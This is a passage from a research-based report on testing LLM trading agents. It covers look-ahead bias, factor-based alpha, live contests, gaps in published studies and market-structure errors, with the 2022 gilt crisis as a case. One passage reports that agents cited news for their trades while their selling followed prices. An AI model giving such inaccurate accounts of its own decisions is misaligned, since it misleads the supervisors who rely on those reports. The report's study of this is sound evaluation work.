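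The researchers tested the masking by using ten LLMs as attackers. Each received the same masked data as a trading agent for 200 combinations of share and date, and tried to identify both the share and the date. The best attackers' first guess at the share was right 3.0% of the time, against 0.3% by chance. No attacker got both the share in its top five guesses and the date to within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the remaining leakage is negligible.

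The results for dates alone are less reassuring. One attacker, GLM-5.1, guessed the date to within seven trading days 16% of the time, against 1.9% by chance. The CSI 300 rose 24% between early September and mid-November 2024, and a model that recognised those weeks could have made money on almost any stock it bought. An agent in the main test also saw 548 trading days of history, far more than an attacker had for each guess. And as Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue, an attack can prove that masking has failed but can't prove that it works.

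In the main test, ten LLMs traded in the blinded condition from January 2024 to April 2026. Five of them beat the index, which gained 37%, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, made 85%. Zhu and colleagues then estimated how much of each agent's return came from choosing individual shares:

return = market + style + alpha

The market and style parts are factor exposures, meaning returns from holding the market or a common style, such as shares that have recently risen. Alpha is the remaining return, which the researchers treat as a measure of skill at picking shares. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive alpha, at +0.2%, which is practically zero. Qwen3.6-Plus had −0.7% despite its large profit, GPT-5.5 had −14.9%, and Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest, at −77.8%.

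So even the profitable agents' gains came from the market and from style, and ranking the agents by profit would have suggested a skill they didn't show. But the test covered only one market and withheld all text, which is what language models are best at using. The researchers also ran the full set of masking conditions on only one model, so the near-zero effect of masking on its returns may not hold for others.

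### Models trained only on the past

A cleaner remedy is to train a model only on text published before the date of the test. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, did this for every year from 1999 to 2024, producing two families of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. A backtest for 2008 can use the 2007 model, which was not trained on any accounts of the crisis that followed.

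The price is lower ability. Little dated text survives from the early years, so the researchers had to pass the 1999 version of ChronoBERT through its material more than 70 times. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, used far more text and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. On seven tests of common sense and comprehension, where guessing would score about 36%, the averages were:

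| Model | Trained only on earlier text? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT (2024 version) | Yes | 48.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model (2024 version) | Yes | 58.1% |
| Google's Gemma-3-1B | No | 58.5% |
| Google's Gemma-3-4B | No | 69.2% |

Kelly and colleagues describe the sacrifice in performance as very small, but their model only matched an ordinary one a quarter of its size. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 31% on a test of following rules about length, keywords and format. A trading agent needs to follow such rules because software has to read its orders.

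These models also provide a way to measure look-ahead bias. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing a date-limited model with an ordinary one of similar size, and treats the date-limited model's result as a conservative lower bound. The findings so far are mixed. In *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs. Models whose training data covered the outcome gained 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation. Using news between 2008 and 2023 to forecast next-day returns, He and colleagues concluded that the bias was only modest, because ChronoBERT earned a Sharpe ratio similar to that of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1.

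He and colleagues may have found so little effect from recall because they used the LLM only to turn news into numbers. A separate statistical model, fitted to earlier months, made the forecast. Recall has less influence on such a forecast than on an LLM's direct answer about whether a share will rise. The result is reassuring for firms that use LLMs in this way, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect in an agent that chooses its own trades.

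For a supervisor, the main drawback is that a firm would rarely want to trade with such a small model. A good backtest of a 4-billion-parameter model is no evidence about the much larger model the firm plans to use. The method also depends on reliable dates, and a web page with an old date can contain newer text.

### Testing after the cutoff and trading live

Testing only on dates after the cutoff lets the firm use its real model and avoids most of the problem. The developer must still keep later information out of the agent's searches and stored notes, and must trust the model maker's stated cutoff. A larger difficulty is that the test period is short and starts again with each new model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had only 17 months of unemployment figures after GPT-4o's cutoff, and a coin toss would call the direction correctly in at least 10 of 17 months about 31% of the time. They reject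 the common practice of using a small sample from after the cutoff to confirm a long backtest from before it, because the sample may be too small to reveal even a large difference.

No current model can be tested this way on 2008 or 2022, because both years fall well before its training cutoff. A firm could have a clean record from eighteen calm months and still have no evidence of how its model would perform in a crisis.

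In live trading, the outcome does not yet exist when the agent decides, so the model can't have memorised it. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies the same principle to official statistics by having models estimate figures before their release. But a year of live results takes a year to collect, and a firm can run twenty agents and show only the best. A test described as "live" may also omit parts of real trading. Xu and colleagues note that LiveTradeBench, which tests models on market data as it arrives, simulates the trades and leaves out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

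### What a supervisor should ask for

Published research sets firms a poor example. Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies of LLM trading and found that none fully documented whether the outcomes could have been in its models' training data. Of the 16 studies where this question applied, 11 disclosed nothing about it. In the larger survey by Xia and colleagues, 50 of 80 systems reported splitting their data correctly by time, but a correct split controls only the data the developer supplies.

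A supervisor should first ask for the exact version of every model in the backtest, its stated cutoff and the dates on which it traded. The firm should report results from before and after the cutoff separately, with the number of independent decisions in each period. If the firm switched models partway through, it should report each model separately. Providers can change or withdraw a model, so the supervisor should ask whether the tested version is the one that will trade.

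For any result from before the model's training cutoff, the firm should run a recall test on the same companies and dates. The method of Gao and colleagues uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers, which major providers make available, and requires no retraining. A high score is a clear warning of recall, but a low score does not rule it out, because another prompt may reveal recall that the first one missed.

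The firm should also repeat the backtest as a blind run and report how often other models could identify the companies and, separately, the dates. If the profits disappear once the names are hidden, the firm has to show that the names carried legitimate information. It should hand over the dated inputs, including the agent's stored notes, and a list of every version it tried. Xu and colleagues found that FinMem, one of the agents in *Profit Mirage*, used the risk setting that had earned the most during the test.

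A backtest may still be useful if the firm can't supply this evidence. It can show whether the agent stays within its position limits, how often its replies are unusable and how much it spends on trading costs. But the supervisor should not treat the reported profit as evidence of forecasting skill.

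## What trading returns reveal about skill

A backtest can overstate returns even if the model remembers nothing about the period. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat analysts' estimates or raised its outlook. After a miss or a lowered outlook, it sells short, which means selling a borrowed share to profit if the price falls. On US data for 2026, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, as many backtests do. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline became visible only at the minute of its publication and the rule traded at the next opening price.

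The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. A headline from 16:05 has the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so the first backtest traded at a price from before the news. Trades on those headlines earned 103.0 basis points each in the first backtest but lost 8.3 in the second, which traded the next morning, after prices had moved. A supervisor who checks the dates in a firm's data should therefore check the times as well.

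An agent with correctly timed news can also profit without skill. It may simply hold shares while the market rises, or get lucky.

### Separating skill from exposure

Suppose an agent keeps 60% of its money in shares, with a tilt towards growth companies, and the rest in cash. It will probably make money in a good year for shares, whatever it knows about them. Economists remove such gains with a factor regression, a statistical method for splitting a return into its market, style and alpha parts. Wang fitted this one to the daily returns of each test run:

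R − R_f = α + β₁ MKT + β₂ SIZE + β₃ GROWTH + β₄ MOM + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R − R_f | The agent's return for the day, minus the return on short-term US government debt (T-bills) |
| MKT | The return on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, minus that on T-bills |
| SIZE | The return on small companies' shares minus that on SPY |
| GROWTH | The return on the Nasdaq-100 minus that on SPY |
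| MOM | Momentum: the return on recent winners minus that on recent losers |
| β₁ to β₄ | Factor exposures: how far the agent's return tends to move when each factor moves by one percentage point |
| α | Alpha: the average return left after the factors |
| ε | The remaining daily ups and downs, which average zero |

Suppose the market beats T-bills by 10 percentage points over a year and growth shares beat the market by 5. An agent with an exposure of 0.6 to the market, 0.4 to growth and none to the other factors would get 8 points of return above T-bills from those exposures (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5). If it beat T-bills by 9 points, its alpha is 1 point. An investor could have got the other 8 cheaply from index funds.

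Alpha is better evidence of skill than profit is, but it depends on the choice of factors. Without the growth term, the 2 points from growth could be mistaken for skill. The regression also estimates one average exposure for the whole period, so it fits badly if the agent keeps moving between shares and cash. And a sound decision can produce no alpha. An agent that foresaw the losses of 2022 and held only T-bills would have had no exposures and an alpha of zero.

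### Six models in three markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, covers a rising US market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022) and a crash with a rebound (2020). The agents choose among 56 of today's largest US companies. The six models range from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to mid-size commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent makes decisions after every fifth trading day. Its prompt describes the state of the market, its own holdings and each of the 56 shares, with recent returns and up to three headlines from the previous 72 hours. The agent starts with $100,000, can hold at most ten shares and can't borrow or sell short. Orders go through at the next opening price, with trading costs. Most of the models traded the periods both blind and with real names. The blind runs also start every share price at 100 and mask well-known people and products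 in the headlines.

To check whether later information has leaked into an agent's prompts, the software replays the agent's recorded replies on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything in the earlier prompts changes, there is a leak. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check caught all of them when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions. When the days were set at fixed points in the period, the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs. A supervisor could ask a firm to run the same check, which needs no new replies from the model.

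Every model's training cutoff falls after 2022, so Wang also tested the models' recall. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any market data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation). For windows after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero. Yet adding real names to the market data did not improve the model's forecasts. Over 43 pairs of runs, agents given real names earned 1.3 percentage points more than those in blind runs, but they also held more of the market and were no better at picking stocks. Masking had a similarly small effect in KTD-FIN, though an agent with a different task might make more use of its memory.

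The table compares the blind runs with some simple alternatives.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best model (average return) | −0.6% and +8.1% | −8.4% and +1.4% | +0.9% and +25.4% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 shares in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

In 2022, when SPY fell, every model beat it on average, but as a group they had only 44% of their money in shares. Claude Haiku 5.5 did best, gaining 1.4%, while making only four trades all year and holding almost no shares. It also had low exposure to the market in the other two periods, when shares rose, so its 2022 result probably came from caution rather than from foreseeing the fall.

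None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Researchers usually test this with the t-statistic, which is alpha divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance). They generally look for a value of at least 2, and the largest here was 1.79. In the median run, exposure to the market and styles accounted for 78% of the return. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents' choice of shares added nothing and may have lost them money.

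A ranking by profit would put the trend-following rule above every model in 2026 and 2020, although such a rule uses almost no understanding of why prices move. Rankings of the models are also unreliable. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which set the aliases in the blind runs, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs that year returned between 1.5% and 16.1%. A firm could advertise the 16.1% run, which beat SPY by four points, and leave out the other five, which all trailed SPY.

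### What the agents traded on

A run yields only one return but often more than a hundred trades. Wang compared each trade with 1,000 versions in which a random share from the same sector replaced the agent's choice on the same day. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average. The agents ranked at the 54th, with no sign of an unusual number of very good runs. Whole portfolios ranked at the 48th in the same kind of test. The shares the agents sold went on to beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

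All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with positive news, but the benchmark's news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with returns over the following week. Wang then removed the headlines from the prompts of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Over 18 pairs of runs, their return was 0.3 percentage points lower on average without the headlines. It was 2.2 points lower when Wang paired each company with another company's headlines. Both differences were within the margin of error.

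The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. But they sold 31.4% of holdings with bad news when they could read the headlines and 31.2% when they couldn't, so they were apparently reacting to prices. A supervisor who relied on the agents' stated reasons could easily have overestimated how much news affected their trades.

In the 2020 crash, the agents sold late and bought back late. Between the market's peak on 19 February and its low on 23 March, the proportion of their money held in shares fell from 69% to 14%. By the end of June, when most of the rebound was over, it had risen only to 42%. The low holding on 23 March was not necessarily a mistake, since nobody could have known that day that the fall was over. But across the three periods, the agents tended to sell the shares that were furthest below their one-year highs. These results suggest that they responded more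 to the fall in prices than to its causes.

The models were much better at following instructions. In a separate test with nine shares and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or investors were avoiding risk. The proportion of its money in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and fell in all six pairs of runs. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. Returns did not measurably improve, and a plain instruction to keep 30% in cash at all times reduced risk about as well. None of the rules Wang tried improved the choice of shares.

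Wang recommends using such agents to carry out strategies that the builder can show have an edge, and setting limits on cash and exposure in both the prompt and the account.

### How many years a test needs

An agent with real skill could also fail these tests, because a year of returns is a small sample. In Wang's runs, the median standard error of alpha after one year was 7.2 percentage points. If conditions stay similar, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, T, so

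t = alpha × √T / 7.2

Setting t to 2 and solving for T gives

T = (2 × 7.2 / alpha)²

For a true alpha of 2% a year, T is 7.2², or about 52 years. Larger alphas take much less time:

| True alpha per year | Years to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 52 |
| 5% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 14.4% | 1 |

Even these figures are optimistic. After 52 years the agent's expected t-statistic is 2, so there is about an even chance that its actual t-statistic will be below 2. To have an 80% chance of passing, the agent would need about 105 years, which is longer than any firm will keep the same model.

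Recording returns every minute instead of every day would barely help, because the precision of an average return depends mainly on the length of the period. Repeating the test also has limited value because, as Xu and colleagues point out, repeated runs measure the randomness in the model's replies but do not create new market histories. A steadier portfolio would help more. If the standard error were a third as large, the 52 years would fall to about six.

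Testing many agents makes a lucky result more likely. If a firm tests twenty agents with no skill and independent results, there is about a 37% chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2.

The same arithmetic shows that any single run in Wang could easily have missed a true alpha of 5%. The average over all 91 runs is stronger evidence against an alpha that large, because the top of its interval is barely above zero.

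### Results that favour the models

That average applies only to agents like the ones in the benchmark. These agents made decisions once a week, often hours after the news, and had no tools such as web search. The largest of the six models were mid-size, and the three Claude models ran with only one seed. The benchmark uses today's largest companies, which leaves out those that have since shrunk. This is why a portfolio with equal amounts of all 56 shares returned 40.1% in 2020. The results also don't cover small companies, where prices take longer to reflect news.

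The influential paper *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested GPT-4 on headlines from after its training cutoff, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Portfolios based on its scores matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days. Nobody could have traded on that reaction, because it was over before an order could take effect. But the scores also predicted the slower price drift that followed, especially for small companies and bad news. Larger models generally forecast better.

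This is good evidence that a language model can judge what a headline means for a company. It is weaker evidence that the profit will last, since Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that the strategy's returns fell as more investors adopted LLMs. The two studies do not really conflict, because Wang's agents traded large companies in 2026, where any remaining drift should be small.

The strongest recent evidence for skill comes from Chen and Pu's *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026). Every night from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked the latest version of a leading US model to rate each share in the Russell 1000 index from −5 to +5. The model found its own information on the web. Chen and Pu then calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-rated shares at the next opening price and holding them for a day. This portfolio gained about 50% over the nine months, compared with 26% for the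 index. Look-ahead bias could not have produced the result, because they collected every rating before the market opened.

The draft gives two different alphas for the portfolio. In the text, alpha is 0.184% a day after adjusting for six factors, with a t-statistic of 2.46. That is about 46% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 83%. The tables give 0.334% a day and a t-statistic of 2.96. Both figures are statistically significant, but a reader can't tell which is right. Chen and Pu describe the draft as preliminary.

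The estimated market exposure of about 0.3 also looks too low, since a portfolio of large US companies would normally have an exposure closer to 1. The portfolio's returns run from one opening price to the next, while standard factor returns run from close to close. If Chen and Pu used standard factors, this mismatch could have lowered the estimated exposure and counted part of the market's rise as alpha. The portfolio's lead of 24 percentage points over the index does not depend on this estimate, but some of that lead may have come from a preference for growth shares.

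Only the highest ratings were useful. The lowest-rated shares did about as well as the factors would predict, whereas the GPT-4 scores in the 2023 study had worked especially well for bad news. Chen and Pu suggest that companies and social media users obscure bad news, which makes it harder for a model to interpret. That is plausible, but a model that could identify which companies would do well should probably have had some success identifying those that would do badly. The result deserves a longer test, preferably with real orders and a record of the model's searches.

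### Trading with live money

Models also can't remember the outcome of a live contest, but these contests have been too short to measure alpha. In Alpha Arena, which the AI lab Nof1 ran in October 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. They had the same instructions and market data but no news, and could take positions of up to 20 times their money. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), after 17 days Qwen3-Max had gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 had gained 5%, while the other four had lost between 31% and 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the same winners but puts the four losses between 42% and 59%.

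A second round began that November, with eight models trading tokens that track US technology shares. Each model traded under four sets of conditions, and only 6 of the 32 accounts made money. Qwen had won the first round with just 43 trades, which an observer might have taken as a sign of patience, but it made 1,418 trades in one part of the second round, where the market was different.

Nof1 also found that small changes in the wording of a prompt could greatly change how often a model traded and how much it held. An agent that understood the market should not be so sensitive to wording. Sina reports that the median model made money on only two of 11 similar platforms. These contests often involve borrowed money and high fees, so they are a poor guide to how the same models would perform with ordinary shares.

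In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed agents on two platforms that their own company had built. On the first, 3,505 users funded accounts with real cryptocurrency, and one model traded for all of them over three weeks in early 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. But the agents paid 2.3% on every trade, so even a skilled trader might have struggled to make a profit.

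On the second platform, users' agents traded cryptocurrency futures and similar contracts at live prices from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. Even without fees, the agents would have lost $148,000 in the first seven weeks. The simulation also favored them by filling every order at the current price. However, the comparison with humans covers only four days, and the human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders.

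The software around the model clearly affected its choices. The second platform displayed the three assets that had risen most, and the agents bought the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was otherwise similar but not displayed. Barton and colleagues also gave 416 recorded situations to several frontier models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. This makes it less likely that a larger model would have fixed the problem, at least for such short-term trades.

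### What published studies leave out

Many published trading systems report better results than these, but readers usually can't tell how much of the profit came from skill. In a November 2026 review, Xu and colleagues checked 18 studies for six threats to a valid result, including the model's memory, and made 108 judgements in all. Some threats did not apply to a few of the studies because those studies described market simulations or designs without trading results.

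| What a study should document | Studies it applied to | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information and trades became possible | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model may remember | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the final version, and how much repeated runs varied | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
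| Results in at least two kinds of market | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

According to the review's text, four studies met the last standard, not six. Either way, most of them showed only how a system performed in one kind of market.

Some of these gaps could change a study's conclusion. The test of FinCon, one of the trading systems in the review, was limited to companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. Nobody could have applied that filter at the start of the test, because it counts articles published later. Trading costs can matter just as much. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of another system, TradingAgents, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

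The review measures how well studies document their methods, and Xu and colleagues did not rerun any of the systems, so a low mark does not mean that a profit was false. They also chose the studies to cover a range of designs, so the counts may not represent the whole field. But short tests are a problem even in well-documented studies. Of ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. With a standard error like the one in Wang's runs, a test that short could confirm an alpha only if the estimate exceeded about 14% a year.

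## How models misread liquidity, leverage and other traders

The agents in Wang's benchmark traded small sums and couldn't borrow, so their orders would barely move a real market and no lender could force them to sell. An agent that manages a large fund can make more dangerous mistakes by misunderstanding market structure, such as which investors have borrowed heavily and may have to sell. Five errors of this kind are especially likely in a system trained on text, because news and price histories contain little of the information that would correct them.

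### What prices and news leave out

The simplest error is to assume that any quantity can be traded at the last price. In the earlier example, the fund that sold its drug-maker shares received less than the price on its screen. News reports usually quote a single price. A price history lists the trades that took place but doesn't show how many more shares buyers would have taken at each price.

An agent may also ignore its own price impact. Suppose it sells a large holding over three days and its orders push the price down each day. If it mistakes the fall for bad news, it will sell faster and push the price down further. It can't learn its impact from past prices, because they reflect other traders' orders, and nobody can observe what the price would have done without a particular order. Developers can build the effect into a simulation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*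 (2026), the price moves with the difference between total buying and selling, and it moves further in a thin market than in a deep one. But of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, only 47 came with an account of how orders were carried out.

Leverage is harder to see because loan terms are in private contracts, and journalists often learn of a lender's demand for cash only after the borrower has sold assets to meet it. Two markets can have the same prices and headlines, yet one is far more fragile because its investors have borrowed heavily.

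A crowded position, one that many investors hold, can look safe while new buyers keep arriving, because the price rises smoothly and losses are rare. It is dangerous because the holders may struggle to sell at the same time. Suppose ten funds each own £100 million of a share that trades £50 million a day. One fund that limits its sales to a fifth of daily volume can sell its holding in 10 days, but all ten together would need 100 days under the same limit. Public records are of limited help in spotting crowding, because large US investment managers disclose their holdings of US shares only once a quarter, up to 45 days after the quarter ends, and leave out their short positions.

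Finally, a system may assume that a relationship between assets still holds after the market regime has changed, as did investors who expected bonds to offset falling shares in 2022, when both fell. Data from before the change can't include the new regime, and for some time afterward most of the available text will describe the old one.

### The cost of an order when volume dries up

Traders often estimate price impact with the square-root rule, which fits large orders in many markets reasonably well:

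impact ≈ σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the price's typical daily movement, Q is the size of the order and V is the amount that normally trades in a day. The full rule also has a multiplier, usually close to 1.

Suppose a fund sells £20 million of a share that trades £500 million a day and typically moves by 1% a day. The square root of 20/500 is 0.2, so the order pushes the price down by about 0.2 times 1%, or 0.2%. The early part of the order trades before most of the fall, so the average loss is about two-thirds of that, or 0.13%, which is about £27,000 on the whole order.

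| Conditions | Daily volume | Typical daily movement | Price impact | Cost of selling £20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | £500 million | 1% | 0.2% | £27,000 |
| Volume falls by three-quarters | £125 million | 1% | 0.4% | £53,000 |
| Daily movements also triple | £125 million | 3% | 1.2% | £160,000 |

A system that relies on the last price would estimate all three costs as zero. A flat 0.15% charge in a backtest would be about right in normal conditions but far too low in the last row, where the cost is 0.8%.

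The rule describes orders that a trader spreads out in a working market, so it is a poor guide to forced sales larger than a day's volume. High volume can also mislead, because forced sellers add to it while other traders withdraw their offers to buy.

### The gilt crisis of September 2022

Many British pension schemes owe fixed pensions for decades ahead, and the value of those pensions rises when long-term interest rates fall. To protect themselves, schemes put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which own gilts (UK government bonds) and borrow against them to buy more.

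Suppose pension schemes put £100 million into such a fund, and it borrows another £200 million to buy £300 million of thirty-year gilts. On 22 September 2022 the yield on these gilts, the annual return to a buyer who holds them until they mature, was about 3.8%. The next day the government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an independent forecast of their effect on its finances. By 26 September the yield had risen to about 4.5%, which would have cut the price of a gilt bought at 3.8% by 11%.

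The fund's gilts are now worth £266 million, and it still owes £200 million, so its own money has shrunk from £100 million to £66 million. It started with three pounds of gilts for each pound of its own and now has four. To get back to three, it must collect £23 million in cash from the pension schemes or sell £68 million of gilts.

Real funds faced the same choice when their lenders demanded more collateral. Funds that pooled money from many small schemes had particular trouble because the schemes' trustees couldn't send cash quickly enough. The funds sold gilts, which pushed yields higher and led to new demands for collateral. By the morning of 28 September the thirty-year yield was about 5%. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the four-day rise was more than twice as large as any since 2000. The Bank expected at least £50 billion of further sales without its intervention,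 in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day.

That day the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October, and the thirty-year yield fell by more than a percentage point. It had set aside up to £65 billion but bought only £19.3 billion. Bank staff later estimated that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

A system that knew only past correlations could have gone wrong at every step:

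| Step | Likely conclusion from past correlations | Facts about positions that it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Yields rise | Pension promises now cost less, so schemes are healthier and will buy gilts | How much LDI funds have borrowed, and at what yield they will run short of cash |
| Lenders demand collateral | None, because prices don't show the demands | How much cash the funds hold, and how soon the schemes can send more |
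| Funds sell and yields rise again | Gilts are unusually cheap, so buy | How much the funds still have to sell |
| The Bank buys | Central bank purchases lower yields, so the danger is over | Whether funds will have enough cash when the purchases end |

The first conclusion was partly true. Higher yields improved many schemes' long-term finances, but the funds needed cash within days. The last conclusion was premature, because yields climbed again in October and the Bank widened its purchases to include inflation-linked gilts.

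An agent that bought gilts on 27 September because they looked cheap would have made a large profit the next day, but only by luck, because it hadn't considered the intervention that raised their price. An agent that made the same trade with borrowed money might have had to sell on the morning of the 28th, before the intervention was announced.

Published text could have given a language model some warning. The Bank had discussed the risks of leverage outside the banking system years earlier, and the model could have learned that pension schemes used LDI funds. But it couldn't have worked out from published articles how much cash the funds had left. The Bank itself relied on calls from fund managers to find out how close the funds were to failing.

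### Language models in laboratory markets

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows what the asset is worth and what every trader owns. Economists have used such markets since the 1980s to study bubbles, in which people push a price far above the asset's known value before it crashes.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran one of these experiments with six models. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded for 30 rounds, each starting with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share's fair value was 14, the amount of cash that would also earn 0.7. Prices in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet markets typically stayed within one unit of fair value, and even those of GPT-3.5, the worst of the six, were off by only about five. The average price across 19 human markets was typically about 21 units from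 fair value.

A later study, *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), tested 14 models in a similar market and found much larger differences between them. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at the fair value of 14, while Llama 3.1 70B was typically off by nearly 11. Its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, priced the share almost perfectly, so a supervisor can't assume that a new version will behave like the old one. Agents across the whole range of models expected recent price rises to continue. After an extra 10% rise in one round, they forecast about 6% more growth over the next ten rounds, though the fair value never changed. Wang's agents also reacted to past prices when they sold late in the 2020 crash.

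Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market that tests how models respond to other traders' beliefs. In each of 50 rounds, six agents forecast the next price, and the current price depended on their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

In the price formula, the 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the fair value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so a shared wrong forecast nearly comes true. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula.

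Each of the 15 models was tested in a market with copies of itself. Four produced bubbles in every run, and another did so in 40% of runs. Humans had produced bubbles in five of six markets. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. The other seven models avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

Models that kept prices stable when trading with copies of themselves did not always do so when trading with other models. The researchers put six different models in one market, only two of which had produced bubbles when trading with their own copies, and a bubble formed in 26 of 50 runs. They also placed Gemini 3 Flash with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always produced bubbles. Gemini started at the fair value, then began to predict what the others would forecast and followed the trend. It earned more than they did and made the price swings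 worse. GPT-5 Mini made the same switch more cautiously, earned less and reduced the swings. Gemini apparently understood the other traders better, so this understanding can make an agent more profitable without making the market safer.

Models may do well in these experiments partly because they have read about them and because the fair value takes one line of arithmetic. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) used another classic design, in which buyers and sellers trade through competing offers, and found that markets of LLM agents approached the competitive price less closely than human markets did. In *Shifting Power*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) found that when LLM agents in a simulated bond market were given even a slight reluctance to trade, trading stopped completely, leaving the market with no liquidity.

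*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated market with a visible order book. Eight GPT-4o agents traded a share with a fair value of $28 for 15 rounds. Two had no special strategy, two were optimists, two were market makers and two were speculators. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but stayed well above $28 when it started at $56.

The experiment's design probably contributed to the agents' apparent failure to recognise an overpriced share. Two agents had instructions to believe that prices should be higher, none had the opposite instruction, and a speculator could not sell shares it didn't own. Lopez-Lira also found that agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. A firm that tells an agent to provide liquidity or follow a trend therefore can't assume it will stop when the strategy becomes dangerous.

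Models follow instructions about character less reliably. Behavioural finance, which studies how psychology affects investors, predicts when people will switch between trading on price trends and trading on company finances. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether 32 agents would switch as predicted. The agents traded five US shares over the 253 trading days of 2024 and reviewed their trading style every ten days. The researchers used prompts to give each of four traits to half the agents, and ran the test with four models.

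| Trait | Expected behaviour | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keeps its style after losses | All four |
| Herding | Joins the more popular style | Qwen-2.5-72B |
| Sensitivity to wealth gaps | Switches when the other style has earned more | GPT-4o-mini |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Turns to company finances when price and value diverge | None |

Simple rule-based agents showed all four effects, so the test could detect them. The two isolated successes are weak evidence, since each had a p-value of 0.04 and chance alone would produce about one such result in the 16 tests the researchers ran. The failure on mispricing matters most here, because an agent that doesn't return to value when prices move far from it does little to resist a bubble. But the agents in this test could not move prices, and a model that failed to imitate human psychology might still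 trade sensibly.

None of these results shows how an agent would behave in a crisis like the one in September 2022. Ouyang and Sui banned borrowing, and Saxena and colleagues' agents only made forecasts. By November 2025, Lopez-Lira had added loans, collateral calls and forced sales to the simulator, so researchers can now test this.

### Would better data and tools cure these errors?

A developer could reply that the agent makes these mistakes because it lacks information, and that it would stop if it had a live order book, a price-impact calculator and a database of investors' positions.

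This is mostly right for the first two errors. A firm's pre-trade controls can apply the square-root rule to every order and block any trade that is too large for current volume, whether or not the model understands the rule.

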